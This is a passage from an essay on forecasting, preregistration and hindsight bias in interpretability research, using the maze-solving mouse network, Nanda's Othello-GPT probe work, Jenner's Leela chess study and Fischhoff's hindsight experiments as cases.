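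The strongest factor was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese near the corner, even when that meant a longer detour. The straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese also seemed to matter, even after allowing for the number of steps to the cheese. That's odd for an agent that only tries to get its reward soon, since only the number of steps affects how soon it arrives. The team had predicted this effect from shard theory, and testing for it was the one behavioural experiment Turner had proposed before the project began.

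Next they tried to make the mouse ignore the cheese. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, and subtracted one set of activations from the other:

**v** = **a**(with cheese) − **a**(without cheese)

This "cheese vector" is a list of 32,768 numbers. The researchers computed it with the mouse at its starting square, then subtracted it from the activations wherever the mouse went. The mouse mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right. Adding random numbers of similar size made its moves incoherent instead.

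Grietzer suggested that the vector might be stopping the network from detecting cheese at one place in the picture. If so, the vector should also work in a different maze with cheese at the same location, and it did.

Positive values in one part of the network, channel 55, track the cheese. When the team set one activation there to a large positive number, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze. This worked reliably towards the upper right and less well elsewhere. The team found eleven such channels. *Paper: Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023), a post announcing the later academic paper, compares ways of steering the mouse. Changing all the cheese channels worked best, and changing channel 55 alone worked worst. The post also confirms that the mouse is harder to steer the further the target lies from its usual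 path to the top right.

### Scoring one reader

At least five readers answered the question about the three descriptions. One gave 10% to a single objective, 20% to several goals and 70% to something weirder.

The Brier score is a simple way to mark a forecast like this. It is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome,

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. The paper by Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, concludes that the network pursues multiple context-dependent goals. If we accept that, the reader's 20% scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64, which is poor. Now suppose the reader had written nothing down, and remembered a year later having thought it was about fifty-fifty. The remembered forecast would score 0.25. More than half of the penalty disappears,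 and the reader learns much less from having been wrong.

The Brier score also gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If somebody really thinks an event has probability p but writes down q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which is smallest when q = p. Exaggerating might pay off once, but on average it costs points.

It's less clear that the 20% should be scored 0.64. The March write-up says the team had until recently made the mistake of describing the mouse's goals as some combination of "get the cheese" and "go to the top right", when they were richer than that. A reader who had put 70% on something weirder could fairly claim to have been on the right track. Turner hadn't said how he would distinguish several goals from something weirder, so two people could score the same answer differently.

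Another question was whether "we will conclude" that the policy combines a cheese-seeking part and a corner-seeking part, so readers had to forecast the researchers' opinion. One reader filled in the blank with "conclude what you want%".

The answers are more useful for showing which results were surprising. Four of the five readers put the chance that the network had a single objective at 10% or less, and the fifth put it at 80%. So the finding that it didn't have one was roughly what most of them expected.

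This affects how much the finding can support shard theory. By Bayes' rule, a result multiplies the odds of one theory over another by

P(result | first theory) ÷ P(result | second theory).

If people with some other view of the network would also have given "no single objective" a 90% chance, the result could raise the odds of shard theory over that view by a factor of at most 1 ÷ 0.9, or about 1.1, even if shard theory had guaranteed it. Against the fifth reader's view, the factor could be as high as 5. Five volunteers are a poor sample of the field, and some may have been sympathetic to shard theory or have guessed the result from the title. But without their answers, readers of the March write-up could easily credit shard theory with a result that most people expected.

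### Ten forecasts with two sets of answers

In the appendix, Turner listed ten distances and asked readers for the probability that a shorter distance would make the mouse more likely to take the cheese, controlling for the other nine. One reader answered all ten questions.

The third column of the table uses the March regression, which kept only four of the distances. The fourth column uses a fuller analysis that the team published in April. In that column, a distance counts as mattering if it alone predicted the mouse's choice better than always guessing the more common outcome.

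| Distance | Reader's forecast | Matters alongside the others? | Matters by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| Decision square to cheese, in steps | 73% | Yes | Yes |
| Cheese to corner square, straight line | 90% | Yes | Yes |
| Cheese to corner square, in steps | 92% | No | Yes |
| Cheese to 5×5 block, straight line | 80% | No | Yes |
| Cheese to 5×5 block, in steps | 82% | No | Yes |
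| Decision square to corner square, straight line | 35% | No | No |
| Decision square to corner square, in steps | 32% | No | No |
| Decision square to 5×5 block, straight line | 40% | No, reversed | No |
| Decision square to 5×5 block, in steps | 40% | No | No |
| Average Brier score | | 0.29 | 0.08 |

Someone who knew nothing could answer 50% to everything and score 0.25. This reader did slightly worse than that in the third column and very well in the fourth.

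The difference comes from correlated distances. Cheese close to the corner square is also close to the 5×5 block around it, so once a regression includes one of these distances, the other adds little. The reader understood how the mouse behaves but misjudged how a regression treats nearly duplicate variables. Turner's wording supports the harsher score, but I doubt many people would call this a bad set of forecasts.

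The "reversed" entry also shows that the results used to score predictions may be unreliable. In March, a decision square further from the top right seemed to make the mouse more likely to choose the cheese, and the team had expected the opposite. A commenter, Dan Braun, pointed out that overlapping variables can make an effect appear to run in the wrong direction. The team reanalysed the data and agreed that this effect was probably a statistical artefact. It also became less sure about the effect of straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese, which it had predicted from shard theory. In a second batch of mazes, leaving that distance out made no difference to accuracy. On 11 March, the prediction about straight-line distance would have been scored as a clear success.

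### Nobody went back to score them

Turner said in the questionnaire that the team would later post its own answers in a retrospective. On 11 March the team again promised a post reviewing its predictions. That post doesn't seem to have appeared. LessWrong lists the posts that link back to the questionnaire, and none of them is such a review.

A commenter asked what the results had to do with shard theory. Turner replied that he wouldn't have tried the project without it and sensed that it had helped him reach the truth faster, but that he hadn't worked out how much credit to give it. He wrote that a more careful answer "will come down to looking at my preregistered predictions and reasoning." I think that is right, so the missing review matters. Readers have the team's verdict that shard theory helped, but very few of the numbers they would need to check it.

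Some of the questions could not be scored. One reader gave a 75% chance that the team would not find a way to get the mouse to cheese in the top left or bottom right of very large mazes at least 33% of the time by editing under 10% of the activations. After the results came out, the reader asked for the figures. Turner replied that the team didn't have answers to every question, and that he had included some "so it wouldn't be obvious what exactly we had found." His off-the-cuff guess was that changing around 11 activations would succeed about 50% of the time for the top left and 14% for the bottom right. If that guess is right, the forecast was wrong about the top left but correct about the bottom right.

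The decoys were a sensible precaution, because a list of only the questions with interesting answers would have given the results away. But readers spent time on forecasts that nobody was going to check, without knowing which ones they were.

The March write-up includes three of Turner's own forecasts about how far adding and subtracting activations would carry over to other systems.

| Forecast | Early in the project | 4 March | 9 March |
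|---|---|---|---|
| Works on agents that play Atari games | 50% | 30% | 80% |
| Does at least as well as a more elaborate edit from an earlier paper | 70% | 40% | 60% |
| Can quickly remove or change a language model's values without retraining it | 60% | 35% | 65% |

This records changes of mind better than most papers do. Turner's confidence fell on 4 March, mainly because a few other vectors had failed on the maze network, and it recovered five days later after results he hadn't yet published. Readers who saw only the first and last columns would think his confidence in the language-model forecast had barely changed.

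In 2024 Anthropic released "Golden Gate Claude", a version of its language model that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge because researchers had amplified one of its internal features. Turner returned to the comments under the March write-up to "claim the points" for his 60% prediction. He deserves considerable credit. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a later extension of the maze study, traces activation steering in language models back to that study.

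Still, he described the old forecast as 60% that the technique would be a big deal for language models. His published forecast was narrower, and he had cautioned that working "well or deeply or reliably" was a separate question. He also didn't mention his 35% forecast from 4 March. If the event happened, the first forecast has a squared error of 0.16 and the March one has 0.42. I don't think he was trying to mislead anyone, and the original wording is still on the same page. But an author who revisits only the forecasts that did well will look better calibrated than they are.

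The readers posted their answers publicly, so the site dated them independently, although one reader admitted having already discussed the results with the team. The team kept its forecasts private at the time. Turner's word is the only evidence for the dates of his three forecasts.

### Registered reports

Psychologists have tried a stronger form of advance commitment called a registered report. A journal reviews the hypothesis and methods before the researchers collect their data, and agrees in principle to publish the article whatever the results.

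Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared the 71 registered reports that psychologists had published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers, which they found by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". The first hypothesis in the article was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

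A gap that big is hard to explain without selective reporting or researchers adjusting their analyses until something works. But authors chose their own format, and they may prefer a registered report when they doubt the hypothesis, since they can publish whatever the result. Over half of the registered reports were replications, often a sign that somebody had doubts, while hardly any of the ordinary papers were. Replications can't explain the whole gap, because only half of the registered reports on new questions had positive results. Those authors had still chosen the format, though, so the 52-point gap probably overstates the format's own effect.

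Turner's promise to publish sounds similar, but he made it when phase one was over and he already knew what the team had found. If the experiments had failed, he could have skipped the questionnaire and nobody would have known. His stated aim was only to keep readers from treating publication as a hint that the methods had worked. The timing hardly matters for that aim, as long as readers believed him, but to protect against selective reporting he would have had to make the promise in January.

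### Is it worth doing in exploratory work?

A registered report suits a study with one main hypothesis and a fixed design, unlike the maze project, where the team's policy was to run fast experiments and look for the quickest way to learn something interesting. Grietzer found channel 55 by looking through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticing one that activated where the cheese was. I can't think of a useful forecast he could have written beforehand, because nobody yet had a reason to ask about channel 55.

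Next, Turner had a hunch that the mouse would follow if he moved the positive numbers in channel 55. This was a precise question he could answer in a few minutes, but according to the write-up, "in a fit of passion, he failed to book predictions before finding out." As a result, the project's best-known result has no forecast, even though the project took forecasting unusually seriously. Writing something like "70% that the mouse goes to the new spot in at least half of ten mazes" would have taken under a minute. It's hard to remember to write down a prediction when you're excited, which is also when it would be most useful.

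Recording an expectation doesn't stop people from seeing what they expect, either. The team had expected to find a cheese goal and a top-right goal, and for a while it dismissed mazes that didn't fit as "exceptions". One reader of the questionnaire had a similar worry, that someone who knows only that a prediction failed has a lot of freedom to explain the error away and keep the assumptions they're attached to. The reader suggested forecasting both what would happen if an assumption held and what would happen if it didn't.

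The team's resampling test shows how a written prediction might have helped. If the eleven cheese channels carry only the cheese's location, then replacing their activations with those from another maze should change little when the cheese is in the same place and more when it isn't. The mouse's move probabilities changed by 0.88% on average in the first case and 1.26% in the second. For eleven other channels, the figures were 0.60% and 0.54%. Turner thought this was a bit weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. The team then gave plausible reasons why the measure might be missing something, and still counted the test as pretty good evidence overall. If Turner had written down beforehand what ratio he expected if the channels carried only location, and what ratio if they carried other things too, readers could judge how seriously the observed ratio of 1.26 to 0.88 fell short.

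Forecasts are easier to write once an exploratory study has produced hypotheses. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studied a network with several targets to collect, and found that the network relied on regions of strong negative activation "rather than developing specialised channels". In the original maze network, the team had guessed that channel 55's negative values were mostly garbage. The probability that a new network will have specialised channels is a natural thing to estimate before examining its internals, and anyone who had read the maze papers could have done so.

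Someone then has to grade the predictions. In *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025), a LessWrong author gave letter grades to a list of three-year-old forecasts about AI and the world. The first was that a post written by AI with minimal prompting would reach 30 upvotes on LessWrong in 2022. The author graded it "probably D", having seen no such post but admitting to not having looked very hard. Checking a forecast about one's own experiment should take much less work, because the researcher already has the data. Turner's team would have had to define some terms and run some extra statistics, perhaps a few days' work, at a time when it had found something much more exciting to work on.

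## Accounts of a finished project rebuilt from notes

Turner's team wrote down its forecasts but never revisited them. Most researchers who describe how a project went have no forecasts, and reconstruct the story afterward from whatever notes and code they kept. The Othello write-up, contrasted earlier with Kwa's KataGo entry, is an unusually detailed example. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published it in 2023 as the last of three posts on a personal project. He wished that more work showed the actual research process as well as the final product.

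### The question

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in Othello. They trained it only on lists of moves from games of random legal play, with no description of the board. They then tested whether it had learned to track the board. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" got about 20% of squares wrong, while a slightly more powerful, non-linear probe got 1.7% wrong. When the team used the non-linear probe to edit the activations to match a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that board.

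In the first post of the series, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda explains why this bothered him. Much of the work in mechanistic interpretability assumes that networks store facts as directions in their activations, which is what a linear probe detects. Either Othello-GPT was an exception, or it stored some simpler facts linearly and the non-linear probe was computing the colours from them. Nanda leaned towards the second explanation beforehand but took the successful edits as moderate evidence for the first.

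Nanda offers some support for his claim that the question was open. Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had apparently predicted that there was a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought it was truly non-linear. Nanda heard about this exchange only later and gives no date or probabilities. It's still better evidence than his memory of being unsure, because two people had committed to different answers.

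### Twenty hours

Nanda began by playing Othello against a computer for up to an hour, since he knew nothing about the game. He also spent about four hours on plotting tools, more than he later thought necessary.

His first experiment was direct logit attribution. A transformer ends by giving every possible move a score, or logit. Its final activations are the sum of what all its components have added along the way, so apart from a rescaling step, the score for a move m splits up neatly:

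score(m) = **u**ₘ · **c**₁ + **u**ₘ · **c**₂ + … + **u**ₘ · **c**ₙ

Here **c**ᵢ is what component i added and **u**ₘ is the direction the network reads off for that move. The neurons in layers 5 and 6 and the attention heads in layer 7 contributed most, counting layers from 0. He then looked at plots of which earlier moves each attention head was drawing on, but didn't get far.

Next he tried patching, which means copying activations from one run of the network into another. He wanted two games with similar boards but different moves and couldn't think of a principled way to make them. So he took the first 30 moves of an arbitrary game and changed only the last one, from H0 to G0. This made one square, C0, go from legal to illegal. For each part of the network he copied, he could then measure how much of C0's score came back:

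recovery = (patched score − altered game's score) ÷ (original score − altered game's score)

The network has about 16,000 neurons, so Nanda tested the ones whose activations differed most between the two games. He first copied the activations of single neurons from the altered game into the original, and found that none of these neurons was necessary. He then copied activations from the original game into the altered one, and neuron 1393 of layer 5 (L5N1393) restored 75% of the score by itself. Both results can be true because a neuron can have a large effect even when other neurons do the same job.

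He dropped everything else to study that neuron, L5N1393. He took the 30 positions, out of 3,000, on which it was most active, and averaged the boards, counting black as 1 and white as −1. Some had black on D1 and white on E2, and others had the reverse, so the average showed no clear pattern. When he flipped the signs on every second move, he found that D1 always held an opponent's disc and E2 always held a disc of the player about to move. C0, D1 and E2 lie on a diagonal, so if C0 is empty, a disc placed there traps the one on D1. The neuron was detecting this one reason why C0 was a legal move.

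A few other neurons made sense on the flipped board but not on the ordinary one. Nanda guessed that the network might store whose disc is on a square rather than the disc's colour. He would normally have checked more neurons first, but he was late for work and decided to train a linear probe straight away. He had never trained one before, but the first long run worked. He had guessed the settings, picked layer 6 because it seemed late enough to be safe, and treated odd and even moves separately to save coding.

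A short calculation shows why the earlier linear probes had failed. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let s be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc's colour, with black as 1 and white as −1, is then s × m. If the network stores m along a direction, a linear probe can only multiply it by some fixed weight w, and its squared error is

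(sm − wm)² = (s − w)²

because m² is always 1. The best w is the average of s, which is zero if black and white move equally often. The probe can learn which squares are empty but nothing about colour. A non-linear probe can combine m with s, and Nanda suspected that Li's had done exactly that.

### What supports each part of the story

Nanda describes the account as roughly his research notes turned into prose. Some parts of it are more reliable than others.

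| Part of the account | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The idea that taking turns was spoiling the linear probe | A note from the time, which he quotes |
| Which analyses he ran | The exploratory code, which he wrote as he went and later released |
| When he was stuck, tempted or excited | Notes that readers can't see |
| How he thought of flipping the board | His memory, and he says he isn't sure |
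| Which habits made the project fast | His judgement after it had worked |

The note begins, "Omg idea! Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based", and then suggests that white and black as such may not matter to the network. It is the only entry in the account written at the time, and it is valuable because Nanda wrote it before training the probe. He says elsewhere that he first thought in terms of the "next" and "previous" player, and he credits Olah with the simpler wording of "my" and "their" discs. The note uses neither "my" nor "their", and Nanda probably would have used those words if he had polished it afterwards.

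The code is good evidence that he did the experiments. It's weaker evidence of their order, because he worked in an interactive mode that lets a programmer run parts of a file in any sequence. It also can't show why he chose one experiment over another.

The account is weakest on where the central idea came from. Nanda thinks he had seen that the neuron fired on alternate moves within a game, on odd moves in some games and even moves in others, and had also looked at individual boards. In the first post, he noticed that some neurons fired every other move, then stumbled on L5N1393 while digging further. In the process account, he found L5N1393 by patching and noticed the alternation afterwards. Neither version is dishonest, and the first is only a summary, but the order of the key steps remains unsettled even though Nanda wrote both soon after the event with notes to hand.

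He does mark some clues that he recognised only later. While he was stuck on the attention plots, he saw heads that drew only on moves of the same parity as the current one, but didn't notice that this was his first hint that the network's computation depended on turns. He also missed alternating bands in another attention plot.

The missed clues also cast doubt on one of Nanda's lessons. He says neurons were easier to interpret than attention in this project, since he made little progress with attention and a lot with neurons. That fairly describes his weekend, but the attention plots contained the main idea from near the beginning. Someone who had played more Othello, or had been in a different mood, might have found it there in an hour and recommended attention instead.

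His main advice is to be decisive, and he thinks suppressing his perfectionism made the biggest difference. He warns, though, that he doesn't know whether working fast suits beginners, that one project is a poor basis for generalising, and that he was probably lucky. This warning deserves more weight than such warnings usually get, because just before he had the idea, he had briefly decided to spend his time on a different neuron, L6N1339. If he had stuck to that decision, he would have been equally decisive but might have finished the weekend with nothing to report.

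### The paper

Nanda then worked with Andrew Lee and Wattenberg on an academic version. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduces the main result with the words "our key insight". It omits L5N1393, the changed thirtieth move, the hours of being stuck, and the puzzle over averaging the boards. A reader learns that the network stores "mine" and "yours", but not what led anyone to try looking for that representation.

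The paper presents the attention heads that Nanda had overlooked as a separate finding, with a figure, and as further evidence for "mine" and "yours", while the account describes them as a missed opportunity. The paper's use of them is legitimate, because alternating heads support the conclusion regardless of when anyone noticed them. But it gives the impression that the main result led to the finding about the heads, when they had been on Nanda's screen before he had the main result.

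The paper reports new experiments and is more than a tidied account of the weekend. According to its statement of contributions, Nanda discovered the linear representation and led an early version, while Lee performed all the experiments in the paper. Nanda had called his attempts to edit the network's board the weakest part of his investigation, since they needed some fiddling and he had tried only a few examples. The paper omits this doubt because the team had dealt with it. Lee tested edits on 1,000 positions. With no edit, the network's predicted moves contained an average of 2.72 errors relative to the altered board. The older gradient-based method reduced this to 0.12, and adding the new probe's direction reduced it to 0.10.

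The paper also corrects Nanda's livelier account, which on its own makes the technique seem easier than it is. Nanda's first edit changed a single layer, and he reported that it just worked. The paper's method edits every layer, and an appendix explains that the network tends not to change its predictions unless the researcher edits enough of them.

Nanda and colleagues also reported what they couldn't explain. From around the middle of the game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, which is odd if it needs the board to find the moves. Loosening the definition of a correct board in two ways didn't resolve this. The team suggested that the network has more than one circuit for the task, but left the question open. Condensing the project preserved this uncertainty about the network but removed the uncertainty about what to do next, which is mostly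 what the account is meant to record.

### What later researchers found

The central result has held up well. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello with different rules, including one where trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" worked on all of them.

The explanation of how the network works out the board has changed more. In 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager reported on a project they had done in a training programme under Nanda. Their best guess was that Othello-GPT uses a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, and pushes the network towards marking B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't carry over to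 other rows, and if B4 or C4 is really "mine", it gives the wrong answer and later layers have to correct it. They couldn't rule out that the network also had a compact general method.

The network can represent the board accurately and still compute it piecemeal, so the phrase "world model" could be misleading if it suggests that the network had learned the rules of the game.

Lin and her collaborators say they looked for neurons that detect legal patterns partly because of Nanda's finding about layer 5, and they found 610 that did so almost perfectly. L5N1393, which appears in the 2023 account but not in the paper, now looks like one of many such neurons. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, and a short set of rules described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5 well. Their example of a pattern to look up is C0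 empty, D1 "theirs" and E2 "mine", the same one that Nanda had pieced together from 30 boards.

Rules like this are only part of the explanation. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons for one pattern. For squares away from the centre, this cut the legal move's probability to less than a hundredth of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with under 1% when the move was legal for a different reason. The neurons matter, but the network can usually predict legal moves without them, much as Nanda's patching had suggested.

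Lin's group later proposed a second explanation for something Nanda noticed but didn't pursue. While studying L5N1393, he saw neurons in the last layer that pushed strongly against the move. He guessed that they compensated for dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, and decided this wasn't very interesting. Lin's group found that such last-layer neurons are common and that removing them makes legal moves more likely. They proposed that the neurons even out the network's probabilities, since every legal move was equally likely in training. Both explanations are guesses. Because Nanda recorded his observation as well as his interpretation, later readers can reconsider what he saw without accepting his reason for dropping it.

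A successful probe has limits as evidence. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found a linear representation of the board even in a single-layer network, but only deeper networks used it to choose moves (*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, 2023). *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. This version could accept a move after one opening but reject it after another that led to an identical board. The version trained on random games, which Nanda studied, did not have this problem.

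Even the word "linear" may not be final. The ordinary probes use 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, got the same 99% accuracy from a more structured probe with

score(square, state) = **r**ᵀ **B** **f**

where **r** stands for the square, **f** for the state, and the matrix **B**, which the probe computes from the activations, records which goes with which. This needs little more than half as many parameters, and the team could recover the old linear probes from it. Two of the three had worked on the 2022 paper that reported poor results from linear probes, and two on the 2023 paper that reported excellent ones. In 2022 the natural reading was "not linear", in 2023 "linear after all", and by 2026 perhaps "linear, as one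 view of something with more structure". Nanda's account preserves what the question felt like to one person at the second of these stages, and no paper from the series does that.

### How papers lose their chronology

Tan writes in two phases, first in chronological order and then by claim, which shows how the order of events gets lost in ordinary writing. In the second phase, as he described it in June 2025, he gives each claim one paragraph and each important claim one figure, and moves details to the appendix where possible. At the end he usually finds that he needs new experiments, so he runs them and repeats both phases.

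Some selection already happens in Tan's first phase. That phase ends when the chronological draft contains every experiment he feels good about, so one he feels bad about may never be included.

Nanda gave similar advice in 2025, after supervising more than 20 papers. He thinks a paper should be a short, rigorous story built on one to three specific claims, with everything else there to support them. Readers will remember a few sentences at most, and they may forget the important details if the author doesn't choose which ones to leave out.

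This is a strong defence. Few people who want to know how Othello-GPT stores the board need to hear about plotting bugs. The truth of the result doesn't depend on how Nanda thought of it, and can be checked by testing whether his probe predicts the board in games it wasn't trained on. Compressing the work can also improve it. Nanda suggests using what you know at the end of a project to run a cleaner, more decisive experiment, and the 1,000 edited positions are a good example. A strictly chronological paper would have given his few early examples too much prominence.

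The cost is higher when the evidence is weaker. Suppose a researcher tries ten unrelated analyses, each with a 5% chance of producing an impressive result by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

A paper that reports only the successful try makes it look like a result that chance would produce just 5% of the time. To guard against this, Nanda tells authors to track which results they had before they formed a claim and which came after, and in exploratory work he distrusts any result with a p-value above 0.001. At that threshold, ten tries would produce a fluke only about 1% of the time. But an author who reorganises a draft by claim can easily lose track of the order in which results came, and readers can't recover it from the paper.

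A correct prediction made in advance can still support a wrong explanation. Nanda describes a toy network whose algorithm he had worked out from theory before the key evidence came in. The evidence fitted and he felt very confident, but follow-up work found that the network used a different algorithm from the same area of mathematics. Knowing that the theory came first would have made his explanation look more convincing.

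Readers also can't tell how hard the work was. The Othello paper could have taken a weekend or a year. For someone deciding whether to attempt a similar project, as several readers of the account later did, knowing about the 20 hours and the spells of being stuck is more useful than a more precise accuracy figure. Nanda solved this by writing two documents for two kinds of reader. This is a good solution, but he admits that the write-up took far longer than the project, which is probably why so few people copy it.

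### Where a chess project came from

Erik Jenner's account of a study of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess-playing network, is shorter than Nanda's. Jenner writes less about what he did each day and more about why he did the project.

Jenner and five co-authors used puzzles in which Leela finds one clearly best line of play. They found that Leela often stores important information on the square where a piece will land on the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. A probe could predict that square with 92% accuracy. This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, at least sometimes, but not that it searches in the full sense of comparing several possible lines. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela does this too, but he and his co-authors had only anecdotal evidence.

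In a section on the project's origins, he says that he had been thinking about how to explain complicated algorithms in networks at a high level, without tracing every neuron. He worried that his theorising might lead nowhere, so he wanted to try a real case and see where he got stuck. This was a bigger reason for the project than finding look-ahead, which someone who read only the results would assume was his goal. Separately, he heard that one of OpenAI's language models was surprisingly good at chess, and then learned that Leela's network was much stronger. Kwa gave less explanation of why he wanted to know how KataGo plans.

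Jenner estimates how much each motive contributed to his doing the project. About 35% was getting practical experience of high-level interpretability, 10% was obtaining a simple example of learned search for others to study, and 10% was finding out whether such search arises naturally. Much of the remaining 45% was that the project seemed fun, along with things like improving his skills. He asks readers not to take the numbers too seriously. That caution is warranted because he worked them out after seven months of on-and-off work, when he already knew which hopes had come true, rather than recording them in advance.

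The overall account is easier to believe than the percentages, because he had little reason to invent something so unflattering. He thinks the results are interesting science but only mildly useful for safety, and says he hadn't thought through how the project would help with safety when he started. His co-authors may remember the project differently, and he notes that they might not endorse his reflections.

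The account also records a change of method that affects how to read the results. The team's first experiments used ordinary chess puzzles, and the effects were weak and noisy. Then they removed every puzzle that a much smaller network could also solve, and the results immediately became cleaner. The filter makes sense because an easy puzzle may not require looking ahead. In a finished paper, though, a filter like this normally looks like part of the original design. Readers who know it was added after disappointing results have a reason to check how far the findings extend beyond the filtered puzzles.

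Jenner says he implicitly assumed that finding evidence of search and understanding how the network worked would go together, which he calls a bad assumption in hindsight. He found the evidence fairly easily with standard methods, but still understood very little about Leela's algorithm. This is a useful warning for anyone planning a similar study. However, he never wrote the assumption down, apparently because he noticed it only when it failed, so no notes can confirm that he held it at the time.

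## What memory experiments and old laboratory notebooks show about hindsight

Psychologists can study the kind of mistake Jenner may have made about his starting assumption because they control what people know and when. In some experiments, they tell one group how a story ended but don't tell another. In others, they collect forecasts, wait for the outcome, and then ask people to recall their forecasts.

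### A war in Nepal

Baruch Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in a medical journal in 2003) reports the classic experiment of the first sort. Students at two Israeli universities read a short passage about an event they were unlikely to know, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. The other four groups also read a sentence presenting an outcome as true, with a different outcome for each group, so three of them were told something false.

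| Outcome | Average probability from students who didn't know the outcome | Average from students who read that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff used four events in six versions of the experiment, which gave him 24 comparisons like these. The probability rose in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

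The outcome students believed in also affected which facts they considered relevant. According to the passage, British officers learned caution only after "sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who thought the British had won rated this fact 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.11. Researchers do something similar when they search old notes for the first sign of the answer. The hint that Nanda later saw in his attention plots was real, but if the answer had been different, he might have found a different hint in the same plots.

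Raising a probability after learning the outcome can be reasonable. Someone who has seen the Gurkhas win two of four similar wars should raise their estimate after the Gurkhas win a fifth. Fischhoff therefore asked 80 more students to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the outcome. Their probabilities for the supposed outcome were still 9.2 percentage points too high on average. They either didn't notice how being told the outcome had affected their judgement or couldn't undo the effect.

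The effect in this second experiment was weakest for the war in Nepal. Averaging Fischhoff's figures for each event gives a rise of only about 1 point for the war, and about 12 points for the other three events. He saw no reason for the difference except sampling error. Many people on the alignment forums will know the war from LessWrong's post *Hindsight bias*, which credits the experiment to a different 1975 paper. The post also says that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was, but "vastly" is too strong for an effect of about ten points.

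In a third experiment, students had to guess how other students, who didn't know the outcome, had answered. Those who had read an outcome guessed 8.7 points higher for it than those who hadn't. Anyone who reads a research log after hearing how the project ended is in the same position as the students who had read an outcome. Kwa's 14 days of work before he plotted KataGo's moves look more careless to a reader who already knows about the corner. Even when a log honestly records its author's uncertainty, a reader can fail to appreciate it.

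### Forecasts about Nixon

In the second kind of experiment, people have to remember a forecast they really made. President Richard Nixon visited China in February 1972 and the Soviet Union that May. For *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) asked students before each trip for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao or the two superpowers agreeing on a joint space programme. The students didn't know they would have to recall their answers. After the trip, they had to write down the same probabilities again or, for any they had forgotten, the ones they would have given at the time. They then marked which events they thought had happened.

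For events they thought had happened, most students remembered their forecasts as higher than they had been. 67% did so when asked two weeks after forecasting, and 84% when asked after three to six months. The effect was weaker for events they thought hadn't happened. About 57% remembered those forecasts as lower than they had been, which could easily be chance.

Fischhoff and Beyth also fitted lines to the typical remembered forecast for each original one:

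remembered = 54 + 0.37 × original, for events the student thought had happened

remembered = 7 + 0.63 × original, for events the student thought hadn't happened

So a student who had said 30% would typically remember about 65% if the event seemed to have happened, and about 26% if it didn't. Random forgetting would also shift memories towards some middle value, but that value would be the same for both kinds of event, and these lines are too far apart for random forgetting to explain the gap. The earlier example of a reader who gave 20% and later remembered 50% was fairly mild by this standard.

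The study has some weaknesses. Only 53% of the forecasters were in class for the second questionnaire, although some of the rest answered by post. The students made their forecasts as a classroom exercise and had little reason to remember them. A researcher who spent a month on an experiment would probably remember the main prediction better, though perhaps not a guess about how long the code would take.

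The errors made the past look less surprising than it had been. The students reported that 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance had happened. Their remembered forecasts contained almost no such surprises. People who misremember in this way get little feedback from bad forecasts, because they remember those forecasts as better than they were.

Other students, who hadn't made forecasts, said after the trips what they would have predicted, and their answers were similarly biased. Fischhoff and Beyth concluded there was little evidence that stating a forecast protects a person's later memory of it. This comparison was less sensitive than the main one, but it matters for recorded predictions because someone who writes "35%" in a file may still misremember the number unless they reread the file.

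### How large and how reliable the effect is

Psychologists often report the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group:

d = (average with outcome knowledge − average without) ÷ standard deviation

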